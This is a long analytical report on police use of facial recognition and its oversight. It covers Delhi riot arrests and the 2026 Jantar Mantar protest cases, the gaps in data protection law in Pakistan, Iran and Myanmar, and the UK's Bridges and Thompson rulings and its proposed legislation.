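In March 2020, Home Minister Amit Shah said that software had identified 1,922 faces from videos of the riots. According to The Week (2020), he said that the software used driving licence and voter ID data but none from Aadhaar, the national identity scheme, and that the police had not broken the Supreme Court's privacy guidelines. Licence and voter records cover ordinary citizens, so the search went well beyond known criminals. The police order of June 2022 can't have authorised the search, because it was issued two years later.

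One of the largest cases concerns the killing of Ratan Lal, a police head constable. Inspector Gurmeet Singh, the investigating officer, told The Wire (*As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?*) that advanced technology had "solved" it. Police used Amped FIVE, which enhances images and video, and AI Vision, a facial recognition product from the Indian company Innefu Labs. Singh confirmed that police had identified all the accused with these tools.

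The Wire also reports that the prosecutor, Amit Prasad, argued in the Delhi High Court that the Amped software was enough to establish that police had the correct person. Enhancement software can make a face easier to see, but somebody still has to show whose face it is, and a facial recognition score on an enhanced frame depends on how the enhancement changed the picture. The identification would be much stronger with a witness, phone location data or a confirmed sighting of the same person nearby.

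By the time of The Wire's investigation, courts had granted bail to 27 of the 29 accused and discharged one. Judges grant bail for many reasons, including delay, so these decisions don't establish that the software was wrong. One man, whom The Wire calls Ali, spent more than four and a half years in jail without a trial before he got bail. He says he was severely beaten. Other defendants lost relatives and livelihoods while they waited.

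The courts eventually reviewed these arrests, but a defendant who spends four years in jail may have served the length of a sentence before anyone tests the match at trial. Only people whom the police charge get this review, so someone whom the software wrongly flags, and whom officers question and release, never gets a hearing.

### The 2026 protest and the High Court

The dispute that has drawn the most attention began on 20 June 2026, when students angry about leaked exam papers started a sit-in at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's best-known protest site. A group called the Cockroach Janta Party led the sit-in. Aishe Ghosh, a former student union president, petitioned the Delhi High Court over how police filmed it.

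According to LiveLaw, Ghosh alleged that police watched the protesters round the clock from a permanent tower and recorded them eating, resting and getting medical help. She said officers had threatened to send students' pictures to their parents and colleges, and had kept filming women whose clothes were soaked by rain. Her case was mainly about filming, which would raise the same questions without analytics. Facial recognition makes the threat to send students' pictures more credible, because it can identify people the police don't know.

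Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, for the government, called the petition "luxury litigation" and denied that the filming was surveillance. He told the court that police film every protest as a routine law-and-order measure, and that hundreds of the protesters were posting their own videos of the protest, so he found it "ironical" to claim privacy in a public place. According to Bar and Bench, he called the filming "absolutely necessary and in legitimate state interest".

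Mehta is right that people at a demonstration expect others to see and film them, but the Supreme Court said in Puttaswamy that people do not give up their privacy merely by being in public. Friends may recognise a face in a protester's own video, but police who match that face can connect it to a criminal record, a home address and every later protest where the same person appears.

The judges wanted to know what rules the police were following and asked whether guidelines that the Supreme Court had called for in 2018 existed, according to Bar and Bench's *Ensuring law and order, not snooping*. IANS (2026) reported that they also observed that the law on privacy was well settled and that similar petitions were pending, which Ghosh could ask to join. The Delhi High Court's order from the 24 July hearing, *Aishe Ghosh versus Union of India* (2026), records only that the arguments were inconclusive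 and sets the next date.

By 27 July the protest was over, and the government said the petition no longer had a purpose. Ghosh's lawyer replied that she still wanted a declaration that the surveillance had been illegal. ThePrint's *PIL over surveillance at Jantar Mantar protest infructuous, Centre tells Delhi HC* reports that the bench told her to "let things cool down further" and suggested a better petition, "general" in nature, that asked for guidelines. The next day the court suggested that she file a new petition after examining the police's operating procedures and the data protection Act, according to LiveLaw's *Jantar Mantar Protests* (2026).

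This makes some sense, because a general case could produce rules for every protest. But if petitioners sue during a protest, it may end before the court decides, and if they wait, the government can say there is nothing left to stop. The Act they were told to examine will also be little help, because its main duties are not yet in force, and the police will be mostly exempt from them when they are.

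### The Supreme Court case

Rahim's petition, filed on 28 July, directly challenges the police's use of facial recognition. He says that police took footage from existing CCTV cameras around nearby Connaught Place, drones, body-worn cameras and extra cameras installed on the night of 23 July. He also says that they processed feeds in real time in a van supplied by the camera company CP Plus, and that officers wore smart glasses with facial recognition. On 13 August the court agreed to hear the petition together with earlier ones on the issue, according to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026).

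During the protest at Jantar Mantar, police sources said four facial recognition units had been placed at the entry and exit points to find wanted criminals, absconders and listed "bad characters" who might "infiltrate the protest", according to The Pioneer's *Delhi Police deploy facial recognition system at Jantar Mantar* (2026). If the system detected a wanted person, it would alert the police unit concerned. One police source said it was meant to keep people with criminal backgrounds from exploiting the protest, and another officer called it both preventive and investigative.

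The police made the same case in an August affidavit. They called the deployment "legitimate and proportionate" and said that it protected public order, life and property, Roy reports in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. They told the court that the database lists people accused of serious offences, not traffic violations, and that the system does not create or keep a profile of everyone at the site. Between 20 and 26 July, the system identified 2,873 people with criminal records, 92 of them linked to more than ten cases each. A special team would investigate only those with serious past cases such as murder or rape, according to Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch ‘criminals’*.

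The claim about profiles could be true if the system deletes unmatched faces at once. According to Roy, the police also said that the technology captures only the faces of people already booked for offences. That can't be literally correct, because the software has to check every face. Deleting a face template also achieves little if the police keep the video. Rahim cites an Indian Express report in which a senior officer said that the police were following no data-retention guidelines during the protests and that the footage might stay on their systems indefinitely.

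The number of people with criminal records is also unclear. Brut's *Nearly 1,000 People Identified After 20 July Parliament March Had Criminal Records*, citing The Times of India, reports that police examined 2,873 people and found that 989 had criminal records. The affidavit says all 2,873 had records. The smaller figure may count only serious offences, but then the other 1,884 people would not belong in a database that police describe as restricted to serious cases.

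Journalists, rather than an official auditor, made the first outside check of the list. At least 25 of the 2,873 people on it were already in jail, according to records described in Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026). Civilsdaily's *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, a summary on an exam-coaching site, says the check covered 205 of the people flagged. It adds that the Supreme Court quashed the criminal cases arising from the protests but let the government proceed against the 2,873, so a wrong match could have serious consequences for the person named.

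Rahim asks the court to stop facial recognition at peaceful assemblies until Parliament passes a law permitting it. He also wants the police to disclose their databases, threshold and contracts, and to let people find out whether the system matched them and apply to have the data deleted. If the court won't order a halt, he asks instead for an impact assessment before every deployment. That would be more than Delhi has now, but unless the court also required an independent review of the assessments, the police would be judging their own plans, as councils do in England.

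## What checks exist in countries with no data protection law?

A data protection law limits how organisations collect and use personal information and gives people rights over it. Most countries now have one. Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* counts 172 by March 2025. Such a law may not bind the police, and India's mostly won't. Pakistan, Iran and Myanmar have no general data protection law, and the authorities in each have added, or reportedly added, facial recognition to public cameras.

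The details vary, but most of these laws provide five things that matter to someone whom the software mistakes for somebody else:

| What the law usually provides | What its absence means for the person wrongly matched |
|---|---|
| A duty to state a purpose | The person can't object that police went beyond the system's purpose, because nobody had to state one |
| An impact assessment | Nobody had to estimate how often the software would be wrong, or decide what officers should do when it is |
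| A right to see and correct data | The person may never learn that a match led to the stop, and can't get the entry fixed, so it can happen again at the next camera |
| A limit on retention | The false match can stay on file for years and count against the person later |
| A regulator that can inspect | The person has to prove the mistake alone, while the police hold the footage, scores and logs |

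As in India, criminal courts review only the cases that police bring, so they can't help someone who is never charged but loses a car or is stopped from travelling abroad.

### Pakistan

Lahore is the clearest case of analytics being added to existing cameras. The Punjab Safe Cities Authority, a provincial government body, has about 8,000 cameras in the city. In August 2025 it was upgrading the software on nearly all of them to add facial recognition and number-plate reading, according to The Express Tribune's *PSCA expands facial, number plate recognition* (2025). Until then, only 600 had facial recognition. Digital Rights Foundation's *AI Systems to Assist Lahore Police in Predicting Crimes* (2025) adds that the enhancements had mostly been used to catch traffic violations and would now have many more functions.

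That December the authority launched "Talk to Camera", which lets officers search thousands of cameras across the province by describing what they want to find in ordinary language. *Punjab launches AI-powered smart city system to enhance public safety* (Shahzad, 2025) lists officials' examples as open manholes, overflowing dumpsters, unusual smoke and "any suspicious activity". The last example could cover almost anyone, so it raises a need for privacy law that a search for manholes does not. By August 2026 the network had reached all 41 of Punjab's districts, and The Express Tribune's *Integrated surveillance reaches all districts* (2026) reports that its AI cameras would be able to identify faces and detect weapons.

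Pakistan's parliament has not passed a data protection law. The information technology ministry published a revised draft in 2023, and Khan's *Pakistan can no longer wait for personal data protection law* (2026) was still calling for its enactment in August 2026. Chambers' legal guide *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) also describes it as a draft bill.

The authority has its own statute, *The Punjab Safe Cities Authority Act 2016* (2016), with sections on the authority's powers, budget, audit and immunity, and one headed "Overriding effect". None of the section headings mentions privacy, public access or how long the authority may keep footage. The Act also provides for rules and regulations, which could cover these subjects.

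The authority says it already has safeguards. Its chief operating officer said that law enforcement agencies must follow set procedures to get its data, and that it follows a privacy policy published on its website, according to UrduPoint's *Punjab Safe Cities Authority A National Security Project*. Those procedures may well stop casual misuse, but they are internal, like Carmarthenshire's, and a person wrongly matched has no outside regulator to ask whether staff followed them. ProPakistani's *Pakistan’s New Safe City Camera Feature is a Privacy Nightmare* (2025) warned that a new live video feature for emergencies carries risks without transparent rules on who may see, share, store and delete footage.

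Islamabad has a separate network with its own facial recognition system, which has reportedly led to about 2,700 arrests since 2023, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI integration in Pakistan's criminal justice system*. That total doesn't show how many of the people arrested were the ones the police wanted. In September 2026 the president approved an ordinance with fines of up to Rs2 million for damaging the capital's cameras (Dunya News, *President Zardari approves ordinance to protect Islamabad Safe City cameras*, 2026). The data protection bill had been pending for three years by then, though an ordinance is quicker to make than an act of parliament.

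### Iran

Iran uses electronic surveillance to enforce its compulsory hijab rules. The UN report *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) describes text messages warning women that they had been seen without a hijab. Iranian media reported that the messages gave no time, place or evidence, and that some women received them at home on days when they had not been out. Some messages went to male relatives. In May 2025, police told one woman that she had committed her fifth violation and had 48 hours to arrange for her car to be impounded for two weeks.

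A woman who gets such a message by mistake can't easily tell what went wrong. The state has several ways of identifying people:

- Cameras watch streets and vehicles. In April 2025 a Tehran official announced 15,000 more of them by March 2026.
- Vetted members of the public report cars through an app called Nazer. They can enter the number plate, place and time, and the system then texts the registered owner.
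- Agencies in Isfahan have combined cameras with contactless card readers and devices that identify nearby mobile phones.

The cause could therefore be a bad face match, a misread plate, a false report, or a friend who had borrowed the car. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran describes the use of AI to identify women as "reported", so facial recognition may not have produced a particular warning. To contest a warning, a woman needs to know what caused it. Some of these cases reach court, and judges have sentenced women on evidence described only as security force reports or "pictures submitted by the police", according to the mission's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2025).

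Iran has no comprehensive data protection statute, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Data Protection in Iran*. But its E-Commerce Law of 2004 requires those who process electronic personal data to specify a purpose, collect only what they need, keep the data accurate and let people see and delete it. On paper, these rules offer much of what a woman who received a mistaken warning would want. However, the guide describes enforcement through the courts and names no data protection regulator.

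Two attempts at a fuller law in Iran failed. According to Filterwatch (2024), which monitors internet policy there, a 2018/19 draft never reached parliament as a bill, and parliament set aside a later proposal. The early draft also had serious gaps. The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, in its *Legal Analysis of Draft Data Protection Act* (2019), recommended adding a right of correction, a right to appeal to a court, and a fully independent commission with the power to stop processing.

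### Myanmar

Myanmar is a weaker example than Lahore of analytics added to existing cameras, because its authorities mostly bought new cameras with facial recognition. Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar facial recognition system threatens rights* (2021) found little transparency about how projects in Naypyidaw and Mandalay would use facial images and number plates, or which officials would see them. After the 2021 coup, the military extended such systems to more cities, according to Reuters' *Myanmar's junta rolls out Chinese camera surveillance systems in more cities* (2022).

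Myanmar has no general data protection statute. In February 2021, the junta added personal data provisions to the Electronic Transactions Law, but they include broad exceptions for investigations and security. The same month, it suspended parts of a 2017 privacy law that restricted surveillance and searches.

Since March 2024 the military has also run a Person Scrutinisation and Monitoring System at checkpoints, hotels and other places. Human Rights Myanmar's *Privacy violations and discrimination in Myanmar* says the system combines AI, digital identity cards and facial recognition, and that the military claims it flagged 1,657 "fugitives" between 7 March and 21 May 2025. But Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* cites sources who said that, in practice, officials were checking people's details by hand against the national database. Fulcrum's *Myanmar's digital authoritarianism* says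 the system reportedly draws on Chinese-made AI camera networks.

Without an inspector, outsiders can't tell whether a system identifies people by face search or by manual check, so they don't know which errors to expect. A face search can confuse two people who look alike, while a manual check can fail because a clerk mistypes a number or the list is out of date. Burma News International's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents* describes an officer who typed in a traveller's identity number and got the result "Black List". The traveller learned of the listing only because the officer turned the screen round. The officer didn't arrest the traveller but refused to let them leave the country. A right of access would have obliged the authorities to disclose the listing.

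### Courts and information requests

Even in a country with no data protection law, courts can protect people under the constitution. In April 2019, Jamaica's Supreme Court struck down a compulsory biometric identity scheme, a year before the country passed its data protection act. That scheme didn't involve street cameras.

In Pakistan, Article 14 of the constitution protects personal dignity and the privacy of the home, and in 1998 the Supreme Court applied it to telephone tapping. A lawyer could plausibly argue that the same reasoning covers face scanning in the street, but no Pakistani court appears to have ruled that it does, or to have restricted analytics on the Safe City cameras. Constitutional challenges are close to useless in Iran, where the UN mission found that the state uses the judiciary as part of its system of repression.

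Access-to-information law has had a modest success in India, where the main duties in the data protection Act have not yet taken effect. But the process can be slow. In one case recorded by the Central Information Commission, which hears appeals over refused requests, an applicant asked Delhi Police about the accuracy of their facial recognition, the databases they searched and any privacy assessment. The police replied in November 2020, a senior officer upheld the reply in January 2021, and the applicant had to appeal again to the commission.

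In July 2022 the commission called Delhi Police's replies about facial recognition "patently incorrect" and ordered new ones, according to PTI's *CIC directs Delhi Police to disclose accurate information on facial-recognition technology*. Later that month the police disclosed their 80% match threshold, but they kept using the software as before.

Access-to-information laws depend on officials who fear the consequences of not answering. Iran has had such a law since 2010, yet its government answered only 12 of the UN mission's 44 letters and did not provide the underlying information in any of its replies. An ordinary citizen who asks about a camera is unlikely to get a fuller answer.

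### Contracts, loans and exports

A buyer can change a system through its contract, and the Punjab authority once did. The BBC reported in 2019 that the authority had found wi-fi cards in the cabinets of Lahore's Huawei-built camera network and had told the company to remove them because they could be misused. Huawei complied and said that its bidding documents had mentioned the cards. The change had nothing to do with analytics, and it protected the authority from its supplier. To protect the public from the authority, the authority would have to write limits on searches into the tender, and there is no known example of that in any of the three countries.

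Lenders have leverage before anyone installs a camera. Digital Rights Monitor reports that a Chinese government loan of $125 million paid for Islamabad's network, which Huawei built with NADRA, Pakistan's national identity authority. A government that finances its own country's exports has little reason to set conditions that make them less attractive. A development bank might set such conditions, for instance by withholding money until the borrower publishes an impact assessment. But no lender's condition is known to have changed how one of these camera networks used analytics.

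Exporting countries have done slightly more. In December 2022 the United States restricted sales of American technology to Tiandy, a Chinese camera company, partly because it had supplied Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Intel, whose processors Tiandy used, said it had stopped doing business with the company. These steps may have made Tiandy's products harder to build, but they did not bar Tiandy from selling to Iran. No Iranian city is known to have switched off a camera as a result.

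The EU has had export rules for surveillance technology since 2021. An exporter that knows a product is intended for internal repression must notify its government, which can require a licence. However, the rules cover products specially designed for covert surveillance, so they may not apply to cameras in plain view. They also don't bind the companies most relevant here. Human Rights Myanmar names three Chinese companies, Dahua, Huawei and Hikvision, as suppliers of the technology used against protesters in Myanmar.

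Vendors could impose limits, and they have more leverage with software than they had with hardware because customers often need licences and updates for years after the sale. No vendor is known to have used that leverage to restrict face matching in Pakistan, Iran or Myanmar.

### Journalism and public resistance

Journalists supplied much of the evidence for the other checks. The trade publication IPVM documented Tiandy's Iranian business a year before the American restrictions, which is the closest reporting came to affecting the supply of these systems. In Pakistan, Lok Sujag's *Life under Big Brother's watch* investigated leaked images from Lahore's cameras and contrasted the lack of rules there with UK rules that let people ask for their own data. The authority nevertheless extended facial recognition to the rest of the Lahore network. Reporting alone doesn't seem to have stopped analytics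 in any of the three countries.

The biggest change came from women in Iran, not from any of these institutions. They refused to comply with the hijab rules, at the risk of arrest, flogging and the loss of their cars. In December 2024 Iran's Supreme National Security Council suspended a new hijab law that would have expanded the use of surveillance technology. *With the war quieting, Iran's hijab crackdown gathers pace again* (Sinaiee, 2026) attributes the suspension to fear of new protests. *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* (Kaviani) reports that by mid-2026 the street patrols had largely vanished and uncovered hair was common.

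But they changed how the state enforced the rules without reducing its ability to enforce them. Warnings and car seizures continued through 2025 under older laws, and the authorities still have the cameras. In August 2026 hardliners were pressing to bring back the suspended law. If they succeed, the police can enforce it with the system they already have.

### Is a statute necessary?

Khan argues that only a dedicated statute works before data is misused. Criminal law generally responds afterwards, while a data protection law makes an organisation justify collecting data, limit how long it keeps the data and show that it is complying. The limits of the alternatives support this argument. Courts, information requests and journalism all take effect late and depend on someone already suspecting a problem, but a person wrongly matched often does not know that software was involved.

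Critics reply that governments tend to exempt the bodies that run the cameras. Privacy International made this objection to Pakistan's 2023 draft. Biometric Update's *Pakistan data protection bill approaches vote and draws criticism from Privacy International* reports the group's view that vague exceptions would let the government deny people access to their data and the chance to complain, and that the proposed regulator would lack independence. With wide enough exemptions, Lahore's police could go on as they do now and still say that they comply with a modern privacy law.

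Even a weak data protection law that exempts police searches would cover other people who handle the data. A government inquiry reportedly found that the details of 2.7 million citizens held by NADRA, Pakistan's national registration authority, had been compromised between 2019 and 2023. In 2026, Pakistani investigators announced arrests over the alleged sale of call records and location data. Duties to secure data and report breaches would help with leaks like these.

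Pakistan's government is also considering oversight measures that don't depend on the bill. The *Data Governance Member Briefing* from PASHA, the software industry's trade association, describes plans for the Pakistan Digital Authority to audit public bodies and issue binding directions. The plans also include human oversight of automated decisions that have legal effects. These measures could matter a great deal to someone who is falsely matched. But the plans as described require data officers only in federal bodies, and Lahore's cameras belong to a province.

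The most valuable part of any such law for a wrongly matched person would be an independent inspector with access to police systems. Rights to see and correct data help only people who know to ask, and police can sometimes refuse for good reason, since telling suspects they are on a watchlist may ruin an investigation. An inspector can check the list, the scores and the footage without warning anyone, and find mistakes that the people affected never discover. A law that exempted the police from most individual rights but not from inspection would be a substantial improvement on what any of these three countries has now.

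## How does the UK oversee police facial recognition?

UK police must follow a data protection law, and an independent regulator can inspect their systems, so a wrongly matched person has more protection there than in Pakistan, Iran or Myanmar. But Parliament has never passed a law specifically about facial recognition. In England and Wales, each force relies on its general powers to prevent and detect crime, has to follow human rights, equality and data protection law, and writes its own policy on when to scan a crowd. Several bodies oversee police use of the technology, and the Home Office's *Options assessment* calls this arrangement fragmented and difficult to understand.

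### Who can advise, inspect or stop a force

| Body | Advise | Inspect | Stop a use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator | Yes | Yes, including compulsory audits | Yes, by a binding notice, which the force can appeal |
| Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner | Yes | Can review how forces follow the camera code, but can't compel them to cooperate | No |
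| HMICFRS, the police inspectorate | Yes, in published recommendations | Yes, with a legal right to information and entry | No |
| Forensic Science Regulator | Yes, through a statutory code | Can investigate forensic work that the code covers | Yes, for that work |
| Courts | No | No, though they can order a force to disclose documents | Yes, if somebody sues and wins |

The ICO has the broadest powers. In 2018 it ordered the Metropolitan Police to change how they ran the Gangs Matrix, a database of suspected gang members, but it is not known to have ordered a force to stop using live facial recognition. In August 2026 it was still urging forces to follow its recommendations on data governance, according to Muncaster's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (2026).

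One reason may be that data protection law is general. It requires police to show they need to process someone's face, but it does not list the crimes or places that justify a scan. In the *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO supported responsible police use and asked for data protection law to remain central. According to Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog responds to govt consultation*, the ICO also wanted the new legislation to be more specific, so that every regulator could use the same provisions.

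The Forensic Science Regulator's powers cover work that helps to investigate a crime or produces evidence for a trial, so they may not cover a street camera alert that only prompts an officer to talk to somebody. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner has the most relevant job but the weakest powers. William Webster took over the post in November 2025, after the biometrics half of the role had been vacant for almost a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

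A separate law, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, covers secret surveillance. The most detailed limits on open use in the street have come from two lawsuits.

### *Bridges*: the police need rules

South Wales Police scanned the face of Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, while he was shopping in Cardiff in 2017 and again at a protest in 2018. He was not on a watchlist and nobody stopped him. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*.

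Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the state may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". The law must be clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, and more precise when the interference is more intrusive. The Court of Appeal considered live facial recognition more intrusive than keeping ordinary photographs but less intrusive than keeping fingerprints or DNA. It is automated and processes sensitive data about large numbers of people the police aren't looking for, but it requires no physical intrusion.

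The court found that the force's rules were not precise enough. They allowed officers to put people on a watchlist simply because the police wanted intelligence about them, and set no criteria for where to put the cameras. The court also found the force's impact assessment deficient, and found that the force had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

Bridges lost on proportionality, the question of whether the benefits justified the intrusion. The judges thought the effect on him was negligible. They approved of the force's immediate deletion of unmatched faces, which they regarded as crucial. They declined to design a better policy for the force. *Bridges* therefore requires police to have clear rules on whom they look for and where, but the police can write those rules themselves.

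### The stop at London Bridge

On 23 February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's software mistakenly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with a photograph of his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother for breach of bail, after an allegation that he had caused Thompson grievous bodily harm.

The judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) records that officers questioned a man and made him prove his identity, although they doubted that they had the right person. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let the matter drop after checking police records about his brother, and a photograph of his passport on his phone confirmed who he was.

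Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued the Met. The Met then reviewed its policy and published a new one in September 2024. It paid Thompson a settlement, and the claimants withdrew their challenge to the old policy. The High Court therefore ruled only on the new policy, and no court has decided whether the stop was lawful.

### The Met's 2024 policy

The policy allows live facial recognition in three situations:

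1. **Hotspots.** A crime hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the speed at which it is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command. The police may also look for missing people in places where they are likely to be.
2. **Protective security operations.** These cover critical national infrastructure, and public events where intelligence points to a likely threat to public safety. The Met used this category at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025 and for several hours at Heathrow Airport that November.
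3. **Specific intelligence.** Police may look for a particular person if they have intelligence that the person is likely to be at that location.

A hotspot watchlist can include people whom the local command suspects of the kinds of crime common in the area, which may range from theft to terrorism. It can also include people suspected of serious crime anywhere in London, people wanted by the courts, and people subject to certain court orders or public protection arrangements. In 2023 and 2024, the Met's watchlists held roughly 10,000 to 17,000 names.

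An officer must apply in writing for each deployment, with assessments of its effects on the community, equality and data protection. A senior officer must refuse if a less intrusive method would work. The Met deletes unmatched templates immediately and the watchlist within 24 hours. It may keep the footage for up to 31 days, but the system blurs unmatched faces for anyone who views it.

### Why the policy survived

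Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy still let officers choose almost any busy place in London. To identify hotspots, the Met divides the city into hexagons, each 400 metres from corner to corner, and scores them on three years of crime data. Police may also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot. A hexagon and the 300 metres around it cover about seven times the area of the hexagon alone, so a limited number of hotspots can make much of the city eligible for cameras.

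Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, estimated for the claimants that the hotspot rules allowed cameras in 85% of the Met's area. Further calculations, made after the Met criticised his method, gave 62%. The judges called both figures "unenlightening" and refused to admit his reports. In their view, a broad power need not be arbitrary, as long as clear rules govern it. They also accepted the Met's evidence that many busy places do not qualify as hotspots and some quiet ones do.

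The court's answer to the legal question is coherent. The question was whether officers act on published criteria or on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection", and the Met's criteria are far more detailed than those of South Wales Police. But the answer also allows a force to give itself permission to scan in most of a city, as long as it writes the permission clearly.

The claimants also left a great deal out of their case:

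- They accepted that police have the legal power to use live facial recognition.
- They did not argue that the policy, or any particular deployment, was disproportionate.
- They did not bring a claim under the public sector equality duty, and did not suggest that the policy broke data protection law.
- They did not challenge its use at major public events.

Carlo and Thompson worried that the Met sends cameras disproportionately to areas where ethnic minorities live. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) calls their failure to develop this argument a missed opportunity. The judges accepted that the Met may have reused a watchlist at a second location, but did not rule on this because the claim concerned the written policy, not how officers applied it.

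Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, called the ruling a "significant and important victory for public safety", according to Twickenham Nub News' *Met Police win landmark court case over use of live facial recognition*. The victory is important, but the court did not find that the technology is necessary or that the Met uses it fairly, nor did it approve any other force's rules. At least 14 forces in England and Wales have used live facial recognition, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, and a court would have to examine each force's policy separately.

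Page reports that Thompson has said he intends to appeal. There appears to be no appeal decision as of early December 2026, so the High Court's ruling stands.

### Do the rulings cover permanent cameras?

Both cases were about temporary operations, but the Met is moving towards fixed sites. SC Media reported that, after a six-month pilot in Croydon, the Met planned to put static cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) links to press reports that the cameras planned for Oxford Street in December will be permanent.

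Carlo told the High Court that London's ordinary CCTV cameras could be upgraded for live facial recognition in future. The judges followed *Bridges* and declined to consider hypothetical uses. According to Page, they dismissed the question of permanent systems like Croydon's as "speculation". No English court has therefore decided whether police may run live facial recognition permanently on a public camera network.

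Some of the reasoning would also apply to fixed cameras. Police can load a fresh watchlist every day, a fixed camera can delete unmatched faces as quickly as one on a van, and it can be placed in a genuine hotspot.

Other safeguards depend on deployments being temporary. A senior officer considers whether each deployment is proportionate at that place and time, and a commander on the day can suspend it. Unless the Met regularly renewed its approval for a permanent camera, a single approval could last for years after the crime that justified it had moved elsewhere. The Met also normally announces deployments in advance, which gives people a chance to avoid them, but notice wouldn't help someone who lives next to a permanent camera.

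The existing legal reasoning is hardest to apply to repeated scanning. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal said that a negligible effect on one person does not become weightier because many other people experience it too. That covers a crowd in which each person is scanned once. If somebody walks past a permanent camera on the way to work and back, the software will scan them more than 400 times a year. Immediate deletion would still prevent the police from building a record of their movements, but the court had no reason to decide whether the effect of repeated scanning would still be negligible.

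The policy also may not cover an upgraded network. It governs a "dedicated CCTV system" for finding people on watchlists, and a town's general-purpose cameras arguably don't qualify, even with face matching added. Page argues that the Met must amend the policy before building permanent infrastructure.

### What the government proposes

From December 2025 to February 2026, the Home Office consulted on a new law. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the department received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, and did not treat them as representative of public opinion. Its separate survey of 3,920 adults found that about two in three supported police use of facial recognition.

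In its response of 4 November 2026, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition*, the government promises a statute for law enforcement "and other public bodies". EconoTimes reports that it would apply in England and Wales, to law enforcement and some safeguarding work. This scope partly addresses the Local Government Association's concern about a law that left councils out. The statute would probably cover North Tyneside's police watchlists, but is less certain to cover Preston's own ban list.

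The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) gives the main proposals:

- Police use must be proportionate and "intelligence led", which means that officers believe wanted people could be present in the area.
- Police technologies must pass independent tests for bias by age, gender and race.
- An independent body will advise on standards and scrutinise forces. In "extreme cases" of non-compliance, it can take enforcement action that could lead to a court injunction against using the technology.
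- A statutory code will set standards for the police, and a separate one will cover businesses that use facial recognition against crime.

The condition that wanted people "could" be present may not restrict much. With 10,000 names on a watchlist, an officer could believe that some of those people could be on almost any busy street. In *Bridges*, the claimant's lawyers asked for a stricter test, a reasonable suspicion or real probability that the people sought may be there. Whether the new law is any tighter than the Met's present policy will depend on the statute's final wording.

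Mandatory independent bias testing would require all forces to do what South Wales Police failed to do. It would also give them a shared standard, which matters because the database used for retrospective searches has had a problem with bias. But testing the software can't show whether police use it disproportionately in Black neighbourhoods, which was Thompson's concern. Somebody has to check that by inspecting where police choose to use it.

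The power to seek an injunction would strengthen enforcement, because disobeying a court order is contempt of court. But as the Home Office describes it, the new body would first have to persuade a judge, whereas the ICO can already issue its own order and leave the police force to appeal. The effect will depend largely on how the two bodies divide the work. The new body is to combine existing oversight roles, and the original proposal named those of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator. The Home Office's announcement does not mention outside approval for each deployment, which EU law requires.

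### What is still missing

Webster welcomed the plan, particularly its reach beyond the police and the new body's compliance powers. He said he had seen live deployments differ from one force to another, and thought national standards could make them more consistent. But in his statement of 17 November the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner listed seven things the government had not explained:

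- which safeguards will be in the statute itself and which in the code
- how police will measure necessity and proportionality
- who will decide whether a particular technology works and is acceptable
- what "meaningful oversight" will involve in practice
- how national technical and operational standards will emerge
- how anyone will enforce the rules against businesses
- whether the new body will have enough resources

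The split between statute and code may be the most important of these for camera networks. Ministers can usually revise a code with less parliamentary scrutiny than amending an act requires. If the rules on permanent cameras are only in the code, a later government could loosen them fairly easily.

### The objections and the police case

Liberty (2026), the human rights group that supported Bridges, welcomed the commitment to a dedicated law but said that safeguards should have come before the cameras. Its consultation response said the new body must be independent of government and police, have enough money and expertise, publish its findings, get immediate access to any information it needs, and be able to enforce the rules. The demand for access is especially useful because a regulator can't ask a court to stop a practice it doesn't know about.

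JUSTICE, a law reform charity, wants the law to depend on what a tool does, not which technology it uses. JUSTICE (2026) says the law should cover tools that identify, classify, track or profile people for law enforcement, whoever runs them, including councils and the tax and benefits authorities. That definition would include searches by clothing. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported that digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter in June setting out what they regard as minimum human rights protections.

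Big Brother Watch (2026) goes further and asks the Met to stop live deployments until Parliament legislates. Its response cites uses at the Cenotaph remembrance service in 2017 and the British Grand Prix in 2023, both of which happened without a specific statute. A halt would let Parliament decide before permanent cameras become normal, but the Met would give up a tool that finds some dangerous people.

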